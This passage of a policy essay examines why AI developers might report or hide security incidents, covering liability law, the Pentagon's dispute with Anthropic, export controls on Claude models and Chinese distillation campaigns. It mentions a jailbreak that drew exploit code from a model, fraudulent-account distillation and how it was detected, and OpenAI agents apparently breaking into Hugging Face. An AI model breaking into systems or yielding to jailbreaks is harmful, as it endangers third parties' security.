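- The benefit to other companies of an early warning appears nowhere in the calculation. That benefit is the main reason for a government to want more reports than companies would volunteer.

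The model also assumes that the company knows about the intrusion. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) points out that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or missed it. Heavy penalties may then punish companies with poor detection along with dishonest ones, and could discourage companies from looking for intruders at all.

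### The 2015 sharing act

The 2015 sharing act lowers R for one kind of information, "cyber threat indicators". Companies may share these with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even where another law would forbid it. They include most indicators of compromise, as well as descriptions of how an attacker got past a defence and what the attacker took. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

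A company that follows the Act's rules gets several protections:

- Nobody can sue it for sharing the indicators.
- Sharing them with the government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Federal and state agencies can't use the shared indicators to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities.
- Exchanging them with a competitor for cybersecurity purposes doesn't break antitrust law.

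A company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to get the protection against lawsuits. An analyst who instead phones the FBI with network addresses keeps the other protections but not that one.

More importantly, the Act protects a company from liability for sharing information about a breach, but not for the breach itself. A customer can still sue over the weak password that let the attackers in, and a regulator can still investigate using evidence from other sources. Some of the events that AI developers see also fit the Act less well than others. The Act excludes conduct that merely violates consumer terms of service, so a developer reporting distillation through ordinary accounts might not be protected. It also doesn't clearly cover influence operations, which don't threaten anyone's computers.

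The Act was still in force in early December 2026. It had lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension. The latest extension became law on September 2, 2026, and runs until December 11, according to EconoTimes. Information that companies share before the Act expires keeps its protection. After that date, many companies could still lawfully share addresses and file hashes, but their lawyers would again have to check surveillance, privacy and antitrust law each time. CNA notes that the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, so a lapse could affect how companies find intruders as well as how they report them.

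Congress gave stronger protection to the reports that CIRCIA will require. Plaintiffs won't be able to demand such a report in discovery or use it as evidence, though they can still seek the underlying facts. Agencies won't be able to base enforcement solely on what a company says in one of these reports. These protections will start only when CISA's rule takes effect.

### Twelve months of leniency

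On November 12, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. According to Shorouk News, an administration official told Bloomberg that the standards agencies had used to justify enforcement might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing important information. In mid-October, by contrast, Eastland had described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

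Press accounts differ on who would benefit from the proposed liability relief. Bloomberg reported that it was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. The Reuters report carried by CNA mentions legal protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treats reporting standards for AI developers separately. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force wanted regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The article quotes a reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

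That wording describes victims, so the relief most likely covers companies that are attacked, including AI developers. On that reading, Hugging Face could have benefited after the July break-in, but OpenAI could not have relied on it for what its agents did. Bloomberg's account is also consistent with broader relief, but a developer whose model had broken into another company would be unwise to depend on that.

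Even a developer that was clearly a victim might not qualify for the relief. Geller describes it as relief for attacks in which AI overwhelmed the defences, so it would not cover theft by an employee like Linwei Ding. A company may also have trouble showing that an intruder used AI, particularly in the first few days, when it has to decide whether to report.

The recommendation doesn't stop private lawsuits, and neither state attorneys general nor federal agencies have to follow it, although Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, belongs to the force and attended the meeting. The government also generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that reports in December 2026 could face a less forgiving regulator in 2029. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) reports that the official statement left unclear whether the new protection would replace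 or extend the 2015 sharing act, and whether reporting would be voluntary.

The day after the meeting, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. The article criticizes a Senate bill, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, rather than the force's recommendation. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, objects that the bill would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them at a time when AI is uncovering security flaws at an alarming rate.

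Much of that objection applies to the November recommendation too. Companies spend money on security partly because failures are expensive. A year of leniency makes failures cheaper just as attacks become more common, and more of the harm falls on the people whose data attackers steal. Leniency also rewards companies that put off improvements, unless regulators check carefully that their defences had been reasonable.

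The usual reply is that governments can't help defend against attacks they never hear about. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made this case in July about Gold Eagle. In that government programme, AI developers and other companies work together to find and fix software flaws. The brief warned that companies would hesitate to share information if doing so exposed them to liability, antitrust trouble or damage to their reputations. The argument is strongest when a company reports a newly discovered flaw in somebody else's software, because that company has usually done nothing wrong. It is weaker when a company ignored warnings about its own network. Defenders of the November recommendation can add that it is temporary and does not affect private lawsuits.

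Both sides might accept relief that depends on prompt reporting, but none of the press accounts mentions such a condition. American aviation has had such a rule for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not after an accident or a crime. A similar arrangement for AI developers could waive penalties for weak security when a company reported a theft within, say, 72 hours, and keep them for companies that hid it. Regulators could adopt much of this without Congress, but they couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits.

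## Fear that a report invites government control

A developer that reports a theft may worry about more than fines and lawsuits. The government might also decide that the company should no longer control its own technology. The argument that this fear keeps companies quiet has four steps:

1. A company reports that a foreign state has copied its model weights, which shows that it can't protect something of military value.
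2. Officials conclude that the state will have to protect it instead.
3. The government restricts who may use the model, demands access to it or takes over its development.
4. Companies see this coming, so they don't report.

The second step is the most doubtful. When a bank reports a break-in, officials look for the thieves and don't take over the bank. When Google reported Linwei Ding, the government prosecuted him and took no known action to control Google's models. But Ding took documents rather than model weights. Officials might react differently if a foreign state had copied a model that can break into other countries' computers.

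### What companies have said

No developer is known to have said that it hid an intrusion for fear of government control. A company with that motive would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of admissions is weak evidence that the motive is absent. OpenAI's executives had other reasons for not reporting the 2023 breach, according to the people who described it to The New York Times.

Some of what companies have said about government control more generally suggests that wanting to avoid it can also lead them to cooperate with the government. In spring 2026, sources at leading developers said they were cooperating with White House plans to vet new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

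Companies also care which officials are in charge. OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Analysts quoted there suggested that developers might change their release plans if they feared national-security officials would slow a model down. The analysts were guessing at developers' motives from the outside, and nobody quoted in the article says that a company would hide a break-in.

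### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, has made the best-known case that weak security will lead the government to intervene. While at the company, he sent its board a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) says that OpenAI told the Times the memo had nothing to do with the dismissal, and that The Information reported the company had accused him of leaking to journalists.

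Aschenbrenner gave a different account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said that he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to board members, and that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. His account of the memo contradicts the company's, and outsiders can't determine which is right.

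It isn't clear which incident worried him. He told Patel that he went to the board after "a major security incident", which happened some weeks after he wrote the memo. OpenAI said it had dealt with the early 2023 breach and told its board about it before he joined. If both have the dates right, he was talking about a different incident.

The dismissal is at most evidence that complaining about security inside a company can get an employee fired. Aschenbrenner had written to the board, not the FBI, and neither side's account suggests that OpenAI's leaders were worried about a government takeover.

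His forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, bears more directly on the argument. He predicted that US officials would become seriously alarmed about AI around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project to build very advanced AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could keep its secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help. He didn't expect officials to seize the laboratories, but thought companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as makers of military aircraft do.

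An executive who believed this forecast and wanted to stay independent would have a reason to hide a theft, since the theft would help prove Aschenbrenner right. By December 2026, officials in Washington were more alarmed than they had been in 2024, but the government was not known to be running such a project, and the forecast's 2028 deadline had not yet passed.

### The government's powers

The government used or threatened to use four laws against Anthropic in 2026:

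| Law | What it lets the government do | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before foreigners can get a product, including foreigners working for the company | The Commerce Department restricted two models from June 12 to June 30 |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make companies put government orders first, and demand information from them | The Pentagon threatened to use it in February |
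| Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems | The Pentagon used it in March, and a court set the decision aside in August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Keep a supplier's products out of an agency's systems and out of contractors' work for that agency | The Pentagon used it in March, and a court upheld the decision in September |

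None of these powers depends on the company having reported anything. The government can also make requests without using them, and a company that needs export licences or federal contracts may find it hard to refuse.

The U.S. government has already used the Defense Production Act to get security information from AI developers. A 2023 executive order from President Biden required them to report how they protected the weights of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

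A full takeover would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. Congress has not clearly given the president power to seize an AI company, and the government would have to pay the owners. Restrictions and compulsory access are therefore more realistic fears than nationalisation.

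### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as an argument over a contract. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

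On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats are inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

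Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

No report of an intrusion or of state-linked abuse played a part in this. In his four-page memo, Michael complains about Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the government did use two other things that came from Anthropic against the company.

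An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to a company that supplies software to the Pentagon. The district court found that the record didn't show whether the concern was about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Anthropic had also assured the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection. The remark still "led to alarm by the DoW and the prime contractor", according to the later appeals ruling, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

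The other was Anthropic's description of how it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The appeals judges treated this as an admission, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The executive's remark to a business partner reached the Pentagon and became part of a justification for blacklisting the company. This part of the case should worry a company thinking about an informal report, because an honest comment to an agency contact about weak defences could be passed on and used in the same way.

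#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had read section 3252 too broadly. Anthropic had also shown that once the Pentagon was running a model, the company couldn't alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

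On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the 2018 procurement law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for the department, but it does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

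The case was still open in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

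Seventeen former national-security officials have urged the court to do so. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. That prediction follows fairly directly from the appeals ruling, but the ruling gives less reason to expect developers to hide intrusions. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused the department's terms and criticised them in public, and a company could report a theft without doing either.

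### Mythos and the order of June 2

Anthropic's own disclosures helped bring about the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, although they concerned a model's capabilities rather than a breach. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April, it announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to this announcement.

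For a few weeks, strict controls seemed possible. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models through a process similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The industry and others in the White House opposed the idea. Even a much milder draft order, due to be signed on May 21, fell through at the last minute.

The order Trump signed is voluntary. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days in the earlier draft. It states explicitly that it creates no licensing requirement. Most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so CSIS doubts that the order changed much.

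Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) is less sure that the order will stay so mild. The firm notes that officials set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process, so they could change it to cover more models without public notice. It adds that officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers.

A developer could see this episode as a reason to report or a reason not to. Anthropic told the government about a dangerous capability, and within two months officials were discussing licences. But the industry then persuaded them to accept a voluntary scheme instead, which might have been harder if officials had first learned what Mythos could do from an attack.

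### The June restrictions

The government imposed much harsher controls ten days later. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It couldn't check its customers' nationalities in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

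The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require one company to get a licence for a particular product without first publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the decision an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

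#### Who told the government?

Accounts of what triggered the order differ. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5. After reviewing a report that it took to be the basis of the order, it said the jailbreak revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without being jailbroken.

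Spencer Fane says the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who also got the model to produce code for exploiting the flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in the June 12 letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The White House told Axios about the Chinese-linked entity with access to Mythos.

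These explanations are compatible, since officials might have worried for weeks about who was using Mythos and then acted when they saw the jailbreak. None of the accounts describes Anthropic reporting an intrusion or a foreign user before the order. But it isn't clear how the White House learned about the entity with Chinese ties, so a report from Anthropic can't be ruled out. Officials could also have read the company's published account of Chinese hackers using Claude, which would have made Lutnick's fear seem more realistic.

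If the jailbreak triggered the order, Anthropic could not have avoided it by keeping quiet about its own problems, because the information came from someone else. Anthropic had also said when it released Fable 5 that every safeguard in the industry could probably be broken. A company can decide what to tell the FBI about its own network, but it can't stop outsiders from testing a product on sale to the public.

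#### The terms of release

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Spencer Fane adds that the company deployed a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, promised the government early access to new models, and set aside computing power for joint research.

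Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic would break its commitments and risk new controls if it hid malicious activity. But if it reported that Chinese intelligence officers had been using Mythos, the department might decide that circumstances had changed. The first risk is easier to avoid because Anthropic only has to keep its commitments, while nobody has published criteria for what counts as a change in circumstances.

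#### OpenAI's paused release

The Spokesman-Review reported in July that the White House, after restricting Anthropic's models, also told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, and later withdrew the restriction. The newspaper says both sets of restrictions were meant to keep the technology from American adversaries, but it doesn't identify a specific event that led to the pause. Spencer Fane describes what may be the same episode in milder terms, saying that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

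There is no public evidence that a report from OpenAI led to the pause. Most likely, officials thought OpenAI's new models could do much the same things as Anthropic's. OpenAI had just seen a rival given 90 minutes to comply with an export order, so it probably felt pressure to agree to a request from the White House.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI could help developers as well as criticise them. After the June shutdown, its staff tested Anthropic's new classifier and called it "extraordinarily strong". That assessment presumably made it easier for Lutnick to lift the controls.

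The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the export-control bureau, whose officials can restrict a model. In 2026 the White House also became more involved with the centre. According to Hindustan Times, in April it abruptly asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days into the job. Some officials thought this was because of the feud with Anthropic. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

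In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics of CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office, who worry that the White House will politicise the centre's findings or soften them to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A developer might instead worry that, before CAISSI's engineers have worked out how serious a problem is, a frank technical report will reach people who could shut down its product.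 Either fear could come true without officials acting in bad faith, because they might treat an early report, which is often wrong, as a finding.

### The case for reporting anyway

The counterargument is that hiding a theft brings harsher control if officials find out. They would learn that the company's defences had failed and that its word was unreliable, which would make a voluntary arrangement hard to justify. By then, the thieves might also have been using the model for months.

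OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that a developer can admit to something alarming and keep control of its models. The attack was far more serious than the jailbreak that apparently led to Anthropic's shutdown. Investigations followed, but OpenAI is not known to have been placed under an export order. Anthropic's report of the visa applications in October did prompt a new demand on the whole industry, but only for faster reporting.

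Models caused both incidents, however, and the fear is about espionage. Officials could blame OpenAI's test procedures for the Hugging Face attack and expect the company to fix them. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of a leading model, officials might well doubt that any private company could keep spies out next time. No developer is publicly known to have reported such a theft, so the central prediction of the control argument remains untested.

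Even less evidence supports the reply. No developer is known to have hidden a theft by a foreign state and then been caught. The closest case is OpenAI's 2023 breach. No government is known to have restricted OpenAI after the breach became public, perhaps because the hacker seemed to have no connection to a foreign state.

As with legal costs, the choice also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would impose controls after 5 per cent of reported thefts and 30 per cent of hidden thefts that it discovered. If it discovered one hidden theft in ten, a company that stayed silent would face only a 3 per cent risk of controls, so silence would be safer. If it discovered three in ten, the risk from silence would be 9 per cent, and reporting would be safer. In general, reporting is safer when

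q × b > a,

where q is the chance of discovery, b the chance of controls after discovery and a the chance of controls after a report.

The low *q* for espionage favours silence, but the cases so far suggest that *a* is low too. The government's harshest actions in 2026 followed a contract dispute and, apparently, a jailbreak that somebody else found. A company that hides an intrusion to avoid government control gives up the government's help, yet no company is publicly known to have come under such control for reporting one.

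The government could make the risk of reporting easier to judge by saying what would lead it to restrict a model. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its standards and for a way companies could challenge a decision, and gave it 30 days to reply. A developer's lawyers would want the same answers before advising the company to report a theft.

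## Threat disclosures as policy arguments

When an American developer discloses what a foreign state or competitor has done to it, the disclosure also supports policies the developer may want, such as export controls on chips, penalties for Chinese rivals, federal support, or lighter rules at home.

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. In the same submission, it argued that American models should keep the ability to learn from copyrighted material so that the country did not lose its lead, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. OpenAI has also written to congressional leaders about computing power as a matter of national security. The main reason OpenAI gives for these requests about copyright and data centres is competition with China.

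The complaints about distillation in 2026 went further, because they accused particular Chinese companies of particular acts.

### Two complaints in February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model had startled investors a year earlier, of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. According to passages quoted by The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

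Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out. The memo added that Chinese developers had improved their methods. They had once mainly copied the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but now generated, cleaned and ranked training data in several stages, according to the memo as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

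The committee was receptive to OpenAI's memo. Its chairman had written to the Commerce Secretary two weeks earlier about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek (House Select Committee on the CCP (2026)). The day after OpenAI sent the memo, FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) also cited the allegations in arguing that Washington should strengthen NIST, which it called understaffed.

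Anthropic's complaint followed on February 23 and gave more figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What it wanted from Claude | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, matching timing, and request data traced to specific researchers |
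| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek was the best-known of the three but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths.

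Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request looked harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent near-identical requests tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

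The evidence is stronger on who was using Claude than on what they did with the answers. Request data that leads to a named researcher is strong evidence of who was involved, if Anthropic read it correctly. But programmers at AI companies also use Claude to write ordinary software, and US agencies later said that MiniMax had done this as well as distilling. Some of its 13 million exchanges may therefore have been routine work, and Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. That is consistent with distillation, but many customers switch when a better model comes out.

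Proving the rest would require evidence from the accused. When OpenAI first suspected DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to show what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

### The case for chip controls

Anthropic's post includes a section on export controls, which the company says it has "consistently supported". The argument runs as follows:

1. Export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese developers in order to preserve an American lead.
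2. Chinese models have improved quickly anyway, which makes the controls look useless.
3. Much of that improvement came from American models, through distillation.
4. Distillation on a large scale also requires advanced chips.
5. Tighter controls would therefore limit both distillation and ordinary training.

The third step needs an estimate of how much the laboratories gained, which Anthropic did not have. Fox News, which obtained the report before other outlets, wrote in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the company could not quantify the gains precisely. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called them "meaningful" and "substantial", and said, "What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale."

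The fourth step is only partly right. Claude runs on chips operated by Anthropic or its cloud suppliers, so Chinese developers need little computing power to collect its answers. Training a model on those answers does take chips, though far fewer than building a large model from scratch. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to affect the later stage of training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. He expects limits on computing power to mainly affect the long initial training runs behind new flagship models.

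Anyone who accepts the whole argument will also struggle to say what would count against export controls, because they would credit the controls if Chinese models stalled and attribute any improvement to copying. The controls may still be good policy, since a laboratory without chips cannot make much use of copied answers. But the February evidence adds less to the case for them than Anthropic suggests.

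Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a model trained on Claude's answers may acquire Claude's skills without its refusals, and that a foreign government could then use it for hacking or surveillance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) made much the same point that month. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so this is agreement among the companies making the complaint. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has since written about Chinese research on distillation for military use. That makes the worry more reasonable, although military researchers can distil many models besides Claude.

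### What the accused said

DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three laboratories had responded to Fox News when it published Anthropic's claims.

Moonshot did respond to later suggestions about its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot thus denied that distillation explains K3's quality, but its response leaves open whether its staff ran the accounts that Anthropic described.

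The Chinese government gave different answers in public and in private. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times. The official said the regulators were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. If this account is accurate, the regulators disputed whether distillation was wrong more than whether it happened.

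Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers have also taken other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that the complaining companies are widely accused of training on data without permission. Thinking Machines, an American company, used one of Moonshot's models to generate early training data for its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as extraction through unauthorised access to build models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that used fake accounts in the same way to build its own models would fall outside that definition.

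The accusations may still be true. Signing up with false details to train a competing product breaks the developers' terms of service, whatever the developers have done themselves. But their own conduct makes "theft" a contested word for what is most clearly a breach of contract.

### Alibaba, and Washington's response

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about what it called the largest known distillation attack. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which would look like ordinary heavy use, so the accusation depends on how well Anthropic linked the accounts.

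The letter also makes a more direct request than the February post. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the letter urges the United States to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories and points out that Alibaba is listed in New York and operates in America. Uren thinks action against particular companies is a more promising deterrent than the government's other ideas, but expects the wider trade relationship between the United States and China to hinder it. He also doubts that Washington can do much about the resellers, because they serve a large market of Chinese students, academics and programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

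By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times. It had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese laboratories since February (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*). The increase could mean more distillation, better detection, or both. OpenAI linked Moonshot to some of the people trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, VOA reported.

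The government had begun to respond in April. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. In it, he promised to share information with developers and to "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memorandum the first major US response to the companies' complaints. A day earlier, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require an official assessment within 180 days, create a public list of offenders and permit sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the bill, observes that the debate until then had relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

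The administration found it harder to punish Chinese companies. In June it had planned to put more than 100 of them, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Uren. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, though over the risk that it would divert advanced chips rather than over distillation. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted chips, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. That month Washington also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Anthropic had argued for tighter chip controls,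 but so had many others, and the government had its own reasons.

#### How far the official advisory confirms the complaints

The NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the accusations on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the three laboratories Anthropic had originally accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

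The agencies may have their own intelligence, in which case the advisory is valuable confirmation. But in the sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list models and skills without explaining how they know. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", so some of the evidence may have come from Anthropic.

Some details in the advisory are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. The dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still do not fit. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody would have needed a fake account to use it.

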